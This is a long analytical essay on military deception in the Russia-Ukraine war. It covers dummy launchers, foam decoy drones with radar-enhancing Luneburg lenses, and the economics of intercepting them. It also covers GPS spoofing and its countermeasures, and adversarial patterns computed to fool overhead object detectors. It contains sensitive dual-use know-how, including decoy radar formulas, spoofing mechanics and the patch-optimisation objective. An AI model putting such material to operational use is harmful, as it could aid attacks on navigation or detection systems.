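A decoy can also protect a particular weapon. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found at a Russian position. The Russians leave such dummies in plain view and hide working weapons close by. When a Russian gun fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the source, and the first weapon they find may be the dummy. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said the Russians had also made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired. The working tank sat in a separate, much better camouflaged shelter.

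The trick depends on when the search stops. Suppose that at any moment the crew is a times as likely to find the dummy as to find the real weapon. The chance of finding the dummy first is then

a / (a + 1)

If the dummy is four times as easy to find, the crew finds it first 80% of the time. Troops can raise a by hiding the real weapon better or by making the dummy more obvious. *High-Value Targets*, a chapter of a 1999 US Army field manual, recommends the second method for command posts, with troops being careless about camouflage at the decoy post so that it stands out more than the real one.

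However, if real weapons usually stand near dummies, a crew that recognises a dummy knows where to search next. The Russians could make that clue less reliable by putting some dummies where there is nothing to protect.

### How a foam drone returns a large echo

The most numerous decoys are aircraft. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed drones, an Iranian design that it builds as the Geran. Alongside them it launches the Gerbera and the Parodiya, simple drones made of foam and plywood. These materials reflect little radar, so unmodified drones would look much smaller than a Shahed. Maurin (2026) says in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that both carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their radar echo close enough to a Shahed's that air defenders treat them as a threat.

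A Luneburg lens is a ball that bends radio waves more strongly towards its centre. The refractive index n measures how much a material slows the waves. In a lens of radius R, at distance r from the centre, it is

n(r) = √(2 − (r/R)²)

At the surface n is 1, the same as in air, so the waves enter with almost no reflection. It rises to about 1.41 at the centre. This gradient bends parallel rays from a distant radar to a single point on the far side of the ball, where a metal coating reflects them back toward the radar. A plain metal ball scatters most of the energy in other directions. A flat metal plate sends a strong echo back only when it faces the radar almost squarely, while the lens works over a wide range of angles.

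Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, roughly the area of a large metal sphere's silhouette that would return the same echo. For an ideal lens and a radar of wavelength λ it is

σ = 4π³R⁴ / λ²

An ideal lens with a radius of 10 cm has a radar cross-section σ of about 14 square metres at a wavelength of 3 cm, some 440 times that of a metal ball of the same size. A real lens returns less, because manufacturers approximate the smooth gradient with a series of shells. Since σ grows with the fourth power of the radius, a lens with half the radius has a sixteenth of the echo, so designers can choose a size to match the aircraft the lens has to imitate.

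Like a flare, the lens is a decoy rather than a form of spoofing, because the radar measures its echo correctly.

The formula also implies that an ideal lens reflects radar about 11 times as strongly at a wavelength of 3 cm as at 10 cm. A Shahed's airframe doesn't necessarily follow that pattern, so comparing radar returns at the two wavelengths might expose the lens, much as comparing two infrared bands exposed hot flares. There is no public evidence that Ukraine does this. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, told the Associated Press that a drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude, according to Ukrinform.

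### What share of the drones are decoys

Published estimates of the decoy share range from under 40% to more than half, partly because they cover different periods. In the Associated Press report, probably from November 2024, decoys made up most of an incoming swarm. By late October 2025, Ihnat put the share at about 40% in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones, leaving 2,066 decoys, or 40%. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put the share for the same month at 38%, and the Kyiv Independent reported roughly 40% in 2026.

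Maurin's article of October 2026 puts the decoy share at 50%. It attributes this figure to media reports without dating them, but its link for the decoys leads to Ihnat's figure of 40%. The 50% may date from an earlier period, when the share was falling. For autumn 2025 to early 2026, 40% has much better support.

Both numbers may be wrong for late 2026, because Russia has changed the mix of drones it launches. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports about 350 jet-powered attack drones in June and 1,500 in July. On one night at the start of December, 52 of 77 drones were jets (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*). If none of the jets was a decoy, at most 25 of the 77 drones (32%) were decoys, and probably fewer, since some of the 25 would have been ordinary Shaheds.

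Jet-powered drones also make the foam decoys less convincing, because radar measures speed and a lens doesn't make a decoy fly faster. A slow radar contact could still be a Gerbera or an ordinary Shahed, but a fast one is unlikely to be a Gerbera. To imitate a jet, Russia would need a decoy with a jet engine, which would cost more.

All these shares count drones by type of aircraft, and some of the "decoys" are armed. Ihnat said that Gerberas can carry explosives. LB.ua (2026) gives the Gerbera's warhead as up to 2.5 kg, compared with the Shahed's usual 50 kg, and the Kyiv Independent reports that a growing share of the decoys carry small warheads. UNITED24 Media reports that Gerberas are also used for electronic spying, and shows one shot down in February 2026 with a mount for a smaller drone. A Gerbera with a warhead isn't strictly a decoy, since air defenders want to stop it. The share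 of harmless drones must therefore be below the reported 40%, but none of these sources gives the number that were armed.

### When a shot is worth its price

Whether decoys matter depends on the cost of shooting at them. Suppose a defender sees a point on the radar and can't tell whether it is an armed drone. Let d be the share of decoys, k the chance that one shot brings the drone down, c the cost of the shot, and D the average damage an armed drone would do if it flew on, counting those that miss.

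The shot prevents damage only if the drone is armed, which has probability 1 − d, and only if the shot works, which has probability k. On average it prevents (1 − d)kD. Firing pays when this is more than c, so the expected damage must satisfy

D > c / ((1 − d)k)

With d = 0.5 and k = 0.8, the divisor is 0.4, so a $400,000 missile is worth firing only if an armed drone would do more than $1 million of damage. Maurin puts Western surface-to-air missiles at several hundred thousand to several million dollars each, so $400,000 is towards the low end. Ukraine's Sting, a small drone that destroys other drones in the air, costs about $2,500 and is worth launching if an armed drone would do more than $6,250 of damage. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) puts the cheapest interceptor drones at $2,000.

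| Share of decoys | Damage needed to justify a $400,000 missile | Damage needed to justify a $2,500 interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $3,125 |
| 40% | $833,000 | $5,200 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $6,250 |
| 80% | $2,500,000 | $15,600 |

Increasing the share of decoys from 40% to 50% raises the threshold by a fifth, while switching from the missile to the interceptor drone cuts it by a factor of 160. A drone carrying 50 kg of explosives towards a power station is nearly always worth a $2,500 shot, even in a raid made up mostly of decoys.

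The value of 0.8 for k is an assumption. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week of November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and neutralised 91% of the other drones. Those are success rates per drone, not per shot, and crews may fire several times at one drone. If they fired twice at each jet and the shots were independent, k would be 0.52, because 1 − (1 − 0.52)² = 0.77. If half the drones were decoys, the threshold for the cheap interceptor would then rise to about $9,600, which is still low.

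The price of a missile can also understate what is lost by firing it. Ukraine has few American Patriot systems and relies on them to stop advanced ballistic missiles. If firing a Patriot missile at a drone lets a ballistic missile through the following night, c should include the resulting damage.

The same reasoning gives the value of telling decoys from armed drones. A defender who would otherwise fire at everything saves c for each decoy identified, or dc per drone on average. If half the drones are decoys, perfect identification is worth up to $200,000 per drone to a defender firing $400,000 missiles, but only $1,250 to one firing Stings. A defender with cheap enough shots therefore has much less need for a better recognition system.

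### What the sender gets for $10,000

Maurin and the Kyiv Independent both put the cost of a decoy drone at around $10,000. If one in 40 decoys (2.5%) draws a $400,000 missile, the defender spends as much on missiles as the attacker spends on decoys. Above that rate the defender spends more, so a decoy doesn't have to be very convincing to be worth its cost.

The decoy would have to draw four $2,500 interceptors to repay its price, so Russia spends more than Ukraine whenever a single Sting destroys one. A decoy may still be useful if it keeps an interceptor crew busy while an armed drone flies past, but it no longer works as a way to drain money. This may be one reason Russia has given the Gerbera warheads and other jobs, although its designers could have wanted a versatile drone from the start.

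The Iskander that hit the inflatable M270 cost $3 million. Robitaille (2025) puts conventional decoys at €30,000 to €150,000, so the missile cost as much as well over a dozen of the most expensive ones. Robitaille also cites the rule that a decoy should cost less than both the equipment it imitates and the effort the enemy spends on finding or destroying it. That effort can be considerable even when the enemy doesn't fire. Viktor Talanov, who designs inflatable decoys, told the British broadcaster Forces News that merely suspecting a decoy slows an operator down, particularly if crews keep moving the decoys. Talanov has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a real launcher can drive away during the delay.

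### Why a defender can't learn to ignore decoys

If Ukraine learned to recognise Gerberas perfectly from their size, sound or flight path, and they were always harmless, the best policy would be to let them fly until they ran out of fuel. Russia could then put explosives in some of them.

It wouldn't need to arm many. Let w be the share of Gerberas with a warhead, and suppose each armed one would do $100,000 of damage (an invented figure). A $2,500 interceptor with k = 0.8 is worth firing at a Gerbera if

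w × 0.8 × $100,000 > $2,500

which means w above 3.1%. Arming one Gerbera in 30 is enough to make it worthwhile to shoot at all 30. If the defender goes on ignoring them anyway, Russia can arm the rest, and the damage rises with no change in what the radar shows. The Associated Press reached much the same conclusion: Ukraine couldn't let anything through, even when it knew that most of a swarm was unarmed.

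A defender with only $400,000 missiles would do better to let Gerbera decoys through, because even one known to be armed has a small warhead and would do less than $400,000 in damage. Arming a few decoys gives a defender reason to shoot at them if its shots are cheap enough.

A learned classifier would have the same difficulty, but it would be harder to notice. Suppose engineers train it on recovered wrecks, and every foam drone among them happens to be unarmed. The classifier could then learn to treat "foam drone" as a shortcut for "harmless", and Russia could make that shortcut fail whenever it chose by arming foam drones. Russia would only have to arm an object that already looks harmless, whereas a decoy builder has to make a harmless object look dangerous.

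Russia has also combined real and false parts on one aircraft. In March 2026, Khomenko reported a downed drone with a replica of an R-60 air-to-air missile on its fuselage and a standard warhead inside. Russia had earlier fitted a real air-to-air missile to a Shahed-type drone. A pilot who closes in to shoot one down now has to treat the missile as possibly real, even after learning that most are replicas.

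The defender's best protection is to measure something that changes when a drone is armed, such as its weight. This is less reliable for the Gerbera, because one carrying 2.5 kg of explosives is much closer in weight to an empty Gerbera than a Shahed is, and the Russians could remove the difference by adding 2.5 kg of sand to the empty one.

### "Good enough" decoys

Two American officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, argue that decoys needn't be very realistic. Their article for West Point's Modern War Institute, which Stars and Stripes (2026) covered in June, describes how Ukraine protects its Patriots with dummies built from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. A team stays nearby to move the fake radar and launchers, and tends to them after a strike as if they were real. The real units keep their radars off as much as possible, so a dummy that emits no radar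 signal doesn't look suspicious.

Cheap decoys can fool Russian crews because the crews often see them through poor drone video. Jamming degrades the video, and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap drones with poorer cameras. From high up, a roughly accurate dummy looks the same as the real thing. Analysts may later notice wooden missiles in the strike footage, but by then the real unit has fired or moved.

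Their evidence that the dummies work is weaker. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. American officials pointed out a similar discrepancy in 2022, when Russia claimed to have disabled more than the 16 HIMARS Ukraine had, all of which were still working. Decoys could explain these claims, but so could double counting, propaganda or the bounties. The ten Kalibrs are better evidence, although the only source is a Ukrainian official.

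Rivero says that crude decoys have been as effective as expensive ones at clogging up Russian targeting. Robitaille argues instead that simple visual decoys are no longer enough, since thermal, radar and multispectral sensors (which compare several bands of light) can expose them. Both could be right about different sensors. Plywood is enough against a cheap drone with a poor camera, but a good thermal camera can expose it if the enemy can get the camera close enough and someone has time to look at the picture. Robitaille notes that the most discriminating sensors, which record hundreds of bands, are still experimental and expensive.

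American field tests support the use of decoys but provide few numbers. In a large test that ended in 1995, attack aircraft flew against the same kinds of target before and after troops camouflaged them. Robitaille quotes the US Army's summary that camouflage, concealment and deception "greatly reduced correct target attacks", particularly when the plan included decoys. The summary gives no figure for the reduction. *High-Value Targets* adds that simple, improvised techniques did well in field tests. In a NATO exercise in 1987, an American decoy with a visual and thermal image of a tank fooled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres.

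Blanks (1994) reports in *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys* that that decoy cost about $3,500, compared with about $3 million for an M1 tank. Blanks had commanded a tank company in an exercise in Germany and placed seven decoys on a weakly defended approach. At night the attackers fired at the decoys and manoeuvred against them, exposing their flanks to real tanks, and lost nearly all of their leading armour. This was a single exercise, described by a commander on the winning side. Blanks also studied decoys in computer wargames and concluded that they helped when commanders built them into the plan, but could endanger the plan when commanders did not.

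The commonly quoted percentages for how well decoys work come from a Chinese analysis cited in *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*. According to that analysis, one decoy per real target raised survivability by 40%, and with three decoys per target, the enemy used 70% more munitions and did 50% less damage. The second result is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If decoys and real targets are equally likely to be shot at, the real ones receive a quarter of 1.7 times the original number of shots, or 0.43 times as many as before, a drop of 57%. The agreement might mean that the decoys were nearly perfect, or that the numbers came from a similar calculation and not from a trial. The 40% is harder to interpret without knowing how many targets survived without decoys.

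### A fake radio call at Kotlyne

Armies can also imitate radio traffic cheaply. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes American troops in Germany practising this by pairing inflatable guns with false radio signals. A listener who locates the transmitter finds something that looks like artillery in the same place.

Édouard Maurin used a false radio call as a decoy, without a dummy. On the night of 5 January 2025, he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. Soldiers were due to occupy a trench at Kotlyne the next day, but nobody at the post knew whether Ukraine still held it. Maurin knew the Russians were listening, so he pretended to be in the trench and radioed for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner. They began checking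 the trench.

The call imitated a proxy feature of an occupied position, and the reaction showed who held the trench. Russian soldiers holding it would want to find out where the voice was coming from, while Ukrainians would have had no reason to search their own trench for a caller. The figures could have come out for another reason, but the timing makes that less likely. Maurin says the command post later used the same trick to pretend to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

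Maurin wants armies to aim such deceptions at the automated chain of sensors and classifiers as well as at commanders. At Kotlyne he saw people react to a false call, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". His caution carries some weight because he now runs Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a false signature when it is repeated, so a decoy may work best the first time.

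The caution applies to most of the cases from Ukraine. Drone crews watching video chose the wooden launchers as targets, and air defenders fire at Gerberas because they can't rule out a warhead. Neither army has published a comparison of how a classifier responds to real and false targets.

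## False satellite-navigation signals

Flares and foam drones cause a targeting system to misinterpret accurate sensor readings. A long-range drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't have to recognise a target, but it must know its own position, which it usually gets from a satellite-navigation receiver. An enemy who falsifies that position can send the drone to the wrong place even if everything else on board works.

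### Position from arrival times

Satellite-navigation systems such as the American GPS work by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sends the signal. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km per second, so a signal that takes 70 milliseconds to arrive has come from 21,000 km away.

With a perfect clock, a receiver could work out its position from three such distances. But an error of one microsecond in its clock adds 300 metres to every distance, and cheap clocks are much worse than that. The receiver therefore treats its clock error b as a fourth unknown and uses at least four satellites. If satellite i is at position sᵢ and its signal leaves at time tᵢ and arrives at time Tᵢ on the receiver's clock, the receiver finds the position p and the error b that satisfy

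c(Tᵢ − tᵢ) = |p − sᵢ| + cb

for every satellite, where c is the speed of light and |p − sᵢ| is the distance to the satellite.

If all the signals arrive a microsecond late, only b changes, because the computed position depends on small differences between arrival times. For example, if a receiver moves 1 km east, the signal from a satellite low in the eastern sky arrives about 3 microseconds sooner, while the signal from a satellite overhead arrives at almost the same time.

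Receivers usually pick up more than four satellites, so they can check whether all the signals fit a single position. This check exposes one faulty satellite, but not forged signals that all agree with one another.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out the faint satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer compute a position. The drone's software can detect this and switch to a backup. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a believable position, so the software gets no such warning.

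A drone's response to jamming can be used against it. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that jams Russian drones programmed to turn back to the last place they had a stable signal. When the jamming stops, the drone heads for its target again, so the unit can keep it circling until it runs out of fuel by switching the jammer on and off. The unit has also spoofed the radio link between drone and operator. For a time, it could send a false command to reconnect, after which the drone disconnected from its real operator, found no new one and fell to the ground.

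### A perfect flight to the wrong place

Suppose false signals add a constant offset e to the reported position. A drone at true position p then reports p + e. Its autopilot steers until the reported position equals the goal g, so the drone arrives at

p = g − e

If e is 1 km to the east, the drone arrives 1 km west of its goal. Its calculated positions match the programmed route exactly, so its flight log would show no error.

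A more accurate autopilot doesn't correct for false signals that shift the measured position by 1,000 metres. An autopilot that keeps within 50 metres of its route ends up between 950 and 1,050 metres from the goal, and one that keeps within 5 metres ends up between 995 and 1,005 metres away.

The designers wanted the drone to reach a place, but they programmed it to make its reported position match that place's coordinates. Doing so brings the drone there only if the receiver is accurate. Every step after the measurement is correct, so the remedy has to be a better measurement or a second one to compare it with.

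An offset that changes over time gives the attacker continuing control. If an autopilot is holding a constant altitude and the false signals make the reported altitude rise by 2 metres per second, the drone descends at 2 metres per second to cancel the apparent climb.

### The Texas drone and yacht

In June 2012, a team led by Todd Humphreys, the engineer who later wrote about Russia's striped trucks, sent false GPS signals to a real drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The signals made the GPS receiver report that the drone was rising straight up, and the drone responded by dropping. The team's article in Scientific American, *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, gives the drone's cost as $80,000 and the transmitter's distance as about half a kilometre. *Drone Hack*, another of the team's accounts, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, gives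 the distance as about half a mile.

The university called this the first unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. The drone used civil GPS, which has no encryption and no way to prove that a signal is genuine. Military GPS signals are encrypted, which makes them much harder to forge.

In 2013 the team did the same with the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off Italy, according to UT Austin, two graduate students on the upper deck pointed a briefcase-sized device at the ship's two GPS antennas. The device's signals started faint and slowly overpowered the real ones, and no alarm went off. WeLiveSecurity (2013) reported that the ship's displays showed a straight course while its wake curved.

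Although the captain and crew knew about the test, the changes of course were too subtle for them to notice out of sight of land, according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*. Crews expect to make small corrections for wind and current, so a few more would not look strange. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys (2017) concluded that ships depend crucially on satellite navigation even though they carry other good sensors, and developed a way to detect such an attack with sensors that modern ships commonly have.

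Conditions in both tests favoured the attackers. The owners had agreed to the tests, and the attackers on the yacht stood a few metres from its antennas. The tests show that a navigation system can follow false signals without any sign of trouble, but they do not show that an enemy could easily mislead a military aircraft from a distance.

### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170, an American surveillance drone, with only minor damage to the undercarriage. Iran says it brought the drone down by spoofing. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the incident as having "underscored — but not proven" the danger.

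The drone's good condition fits the claim, because a spoofed drone could have landed under its own control. But a drone that lost contact with its operators after a fault might also have come down fairly gently. The Texas test six months later doesn't prove the claim either, because it spoofed civil signals and a military drone would normally use encrypted ones.

### Counting diverted drones over Ukraine

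Ukraine has used spoofing on a much larger scale against Russia's Shahed drones. Its best-known system, Pokrova, feeds them false coordinates so that they drift off course, according to a study by Terzi and Khomovska for Ukraine's Snake Island Institute.

The clearest evidence that Ukraine broadcasts false positions comes from civilians. Euronews (2024) reported that in late 2024 Ukrainians posted screenshots of map apps that placed them in Russia or Belarus. A jammed phone would have shown no position or an old one.

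Independent evidence also indicates that drones went astray. The Belarusian Hajun Project, a monitoring group, counted 151 Shaheds entering Belarus in November 2024, according to Warrior Maven. Hardie, an analyst, told Euronews that spoofing has to turn a drone gradually, which may explain why so many ended up in Belarus and not back in Russia.

It is harder to say what share of drones Ukraine diverted. The table gives Ukrainian counts for four attacks.

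| Attack | Launched | Shot down | Diverted or "lost" | Share diverted or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | 188 | 76 | 95 | 51% |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | – | 50 | 45% |
| 12–13 February 2025 | 140 | 85 | 52 | 37% |
| 23–24 February 2025 | 185 | 113 | 71 | 38% |

UNITED24 Media attributed all 95 diversions in the first row to spoofing. It also reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, credited electronic warfare in general for the 50 in the second row. The February figures come from Ukraine's Air Force, as reported in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces down 85 Russian drones, 52 lost from tracking* and *Ukrainian forces shoot down 113 Russian drones, 71 more disappear from radar*.

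The number of drones reported "lost" is a weak measure of how many were spoofed. In the two February attacks, 321 of the 325 drones launched were either shot down or lost, so "lost" seems to have covered almost any drone that wasn't shot down and did no known damage. The Air Force described the 52 lost on 12–13 February as decoys. A foam decoy that ran out of fuel over an empty field would count the same as an armed Shahed that Pokrova had sent to Belarus.

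Gaps in tracking may also have distorted the counts. Until the Air Force changed its method, drones that crossed from one region to another could disappear from the statistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026).

Later figures make it even harder to separate spoofing from other causes. After an attack with 466 drones in December 2025, the Air Force gave a single total of 417 "shot down or suppressed". Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) says that spoofing tricked some Shaheds into landing, but the total doesn't show how many. In 2026 Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, said that electronic warfare neutralised more than half of enemy aerial targets (Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*).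 That figure also includes jamming and the disruption of control and video links, and Skoretskyi was reporting on work he oversees.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December 2026 that electronic warfare can neither bring down a Shahed nor direct it to a particular area (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026)). This contradicts the stronger claims about sending drones back to Russia, but not the evidence from Belarus, because pushing a drone off its route is easier than choosing where it ends up. A transmitter covering a wide area may give every receiver in range the same false position, and each drone would then turn in a direction that depends on its own route. Russia's drones had also changed a lot in the two years since the Belarus counts.

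Russia uses the same methods. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that Russian jamming and spoofing from the Kaliningrad region affects the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones.

### Antennas with many elements

Russia first responded by improving its antennas. Real satellite signals come from many points across the sky, while false ones often come from a single transmitter near the ground. In an antenna with several elements, each element receives a signal at a slightly different moment, and the receiver can use these differences to work out the signal's direction. It can then combine the elements' outputs so that signals from an unwanted direction cancel out. In principle, an antenna with N elements can block N − 1 directions at once, so the 16-element antennas on newer Shaheds could block up to 15.

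Anokhin lists these antennas among the reasons more Shaheds got through in 2025. Hits rose from about 3% of launches in January and February to 17% in December. The antennas probably helped, but the figures don't show by how much, because Russia also attacked more places near the front, fitted drones with cameras and modems so that operators could steer around defences, and launched so many drones that they wore down Ukraine's air defences.

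### Dead reckoning and the compass

A drone can also check its satellite position against its own motion. An inertial navigation system uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure how the drone speeds up and turns, then estimates how far it has travelled and in which direction. Radio signals can't falsify these measurements. If the satellite position suddenly jumps by 1 km but the inertial estimate doesn't, the software can reject the jump.

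A slow drift is much harder to catch, because inertial estimates drift too. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second and its heading is wrong by 1°. It then moves sideways at

50 × sin 1° ≈ 0.87 metres per second

which adds up to about 3.1 km in an hour. A false satellite signal that drifted sideways at the same rate would look just like this ordinary error, so the check would have to tolerate it. If the drone knew its heading to within 0.2°, the inertial error would be only about 630 metres after an hour, and the same false drift would stand out.

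This is probably why a better compass matters. Since late summer 2026, Ukrainian intelligence has found a new module called MOKH in Russia's Geran drones (Militarnyi, *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones*, 2026). According to Katola's *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone* (2026), the module contains an American-made magnetic sensor that reduces gyroscope drift.

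### Matching the ground

When two measurements disagree, the software can detect an error but can't determine which one to trust. A third measurement can show which is wrong. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 now has satellite navigation, inertial navigation and a camera system called Susanin. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the route, and in flight the computer compares them with the camera's images. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov as saying that ordinary images from Google are good enough for basic orientation. Russia had already used similar technology on smaller drones, including the Lancet.

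False radio signals can't change what a drone's camera sees, but navigating by matching images has its own weakness. Beskrestnov has warned that Ukraine may have to turn off its road lights at night (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*).

Preventing a drone from knowing its position doesn't make it harmless either. On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine had blocked both GPS and radio control over the city, so the drones were choosing targets with their onboard systems and hitting "anywhere". This is one official's explanation, given on the day of the attack. If it is right, few of the drones can have had image matching that worked well over the city, because a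 drone that could find its position that way could have flown on to its programmed target.

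## Computed patterns against overhead detectors

A drone that picks its own targets by camera, as some Russian drones apparently did over Kyiv, relies on a recognition model. The Russian crews who painted stripes on their trucks by hand could only guess how Ukrainian software would respond. Someone with a copy of the model can do better by computing an adversarial pattern, a surface pattern designed to make that particular model fail. Researchers usually print the pattern on a flat sheet and lay it on or beside a vehicle.

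### Training in reverse

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit a fixed set of images, whereas computing a pattern keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only the part of the image that the pattern covers.

The program starts with a pattern of random colours. It pastes the pattern onto a vehicle in a photograph, runs the detector and reads the vehicle score. It then calculates, for each pixel of the pattern, whether slightly more red, green or blue would lower that score, and changes the pixel accordingly. It repeats this thousands of times.

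A pattern tuned to one photograph usually fails on the next, so the program draws a new photograph and new conditions at each step. It looks for the pattern P that minimises

J(P) = E[ s( f( R(P, x, c) ) ) ] + αN(P) + βV(P)

Here x is a photograph containing vehicles, and c is a set of conditions such as viewing angle, distance, brightness and printing errors. R(P, x, c) is the photograph with the pattern P added as it would look under those conditions. The detector f has fixed weights, and s is the highest vehicle score in its output. E is the average over random draws of x and c. N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and V is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The numbers α and β set the weights of the two penalties.

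Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-PGA* that an average can hide failures. Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's score to 0.1 under nine conditions out of ten but leaves it at 0.9 under the tenth, while another gives 0.2 under all ten. The first has the better average, 0.18 against 0.20. But if the detector reports anything above 0.5, it will find a vehicle with the first pattern under the tenth condition and never find one with the second. A drone circling overhead sees a vehicle under many conditions, so the second pattern would be safer. Lou and colleagues therefore search for the worst conditions while computing a pattern and concentrate on those.

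### Aircraft in satellite images

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to try computed patterns on overhead images. The team came mainly from the Dutch research organisation TNO and included a member from the Dutch defence ministry. They wanted an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to use on large objects such as aircraft.

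The team computed patterns against YOLOv2, one of a widely used family of fast detectors, and pasted them into about 850 test images. For comparison, they also pasted in random noise of the same size. The table shows average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the aircraft and raises few false alarms. The team counted the detector's results on unaltered images as correct, so average precision on those images was 100%.

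| Pattern | With random noise | With the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large pattern was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the aircraft, or 4% of its area. It nearly eliminated detection, but noise of the same size had half the effect. The small pattern took up 1% of the box, and almost all of its effect came from the computed design. A less colourful version was much less effective, which is a drawback for anyone who also wants to hide from people.

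The team expected similar results from a printed pattern but didn't print one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) points out that several early studies of overhead images included only digital tests.

### Real cars in Adelaide

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patterns on and around real cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One pattern was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car. The detector was YOLOv3, retrained on overhead images of cars.

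In the street, the roof pattern cut the detector's average score for a car by 66% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The strips cut it by 57% for a grey car and 25% for a white one. In the car park, the roof pattern cut the scores of three cars by 25%, 49% and 79%. The paper's text gives a range of 25% to 85%, but the largest cut in its table is about 80%.

These results are good evidence that a printed pattern can lower a detector's scores for a real car seen from above. They are weaker evidence of how much the computed design contributes, because the team tested random patterns only digitally. Random patterns on car roofs cut scores by 29% in the street images, far less than the printed patterns did. In the car park images, they cut scores by 51%, more than the printed pattern did on two of the three real cars.

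A lower score also doesn't always hide the car. If a car scores 0.9 and the pattern cuts that by 25%, it still scores about 0.68, well above the usual threshold of 0.5.

Du and colleagues also gave the attacker several advantages. The attacker had access to the detector and computed each pattern from photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height as in the final test.

### The Jeep in the desert

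*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested printed patterns under harder conditions. The team, mostly from the American research organisation RAND, attached the patterns to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it from a drone as it drove around a property in the Californian desert. Most of the footage was shot from 400 feet (about 120 metres).

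Their patterns were meant to work as both decoys and camouflage, making the detector report many objects that weren't there and overlook real ones nearby. The team ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the footage and found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

The same printed sheets caused false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone, so printing wasn't the main problem. The patterns also worked when the team inserted them digitally into the desert images. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the problem was scale. In a purely digital test, shrinking either the pattern or the image around it to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect.

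The change of scale in the desert was far larger. The team computed some of the patterns on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. At that scale, a pattern 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres wide, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. From 120 metres up, a camera with an 80° field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide would record that print as a square about 11 pixels across, losing most of the computed detail.

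The team also skipped most of the averaging over conditions. They varied the scale for only one pattern, between half and double, and didn't vary rotation or brightness for any. That pattern failed too, but that fourfold range is small next to a fortyfold change. The experiment therefore shows that patterns computed without much variation are fragile. It is weaker evidence about patterns like Du's, which the Adelaide team computed for a known height and a range of lighting. Hartnett and colleagues accept that better methods might succeed, but doubt that patterns would work across a wide range of real conditions.

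### Patterns on the ground

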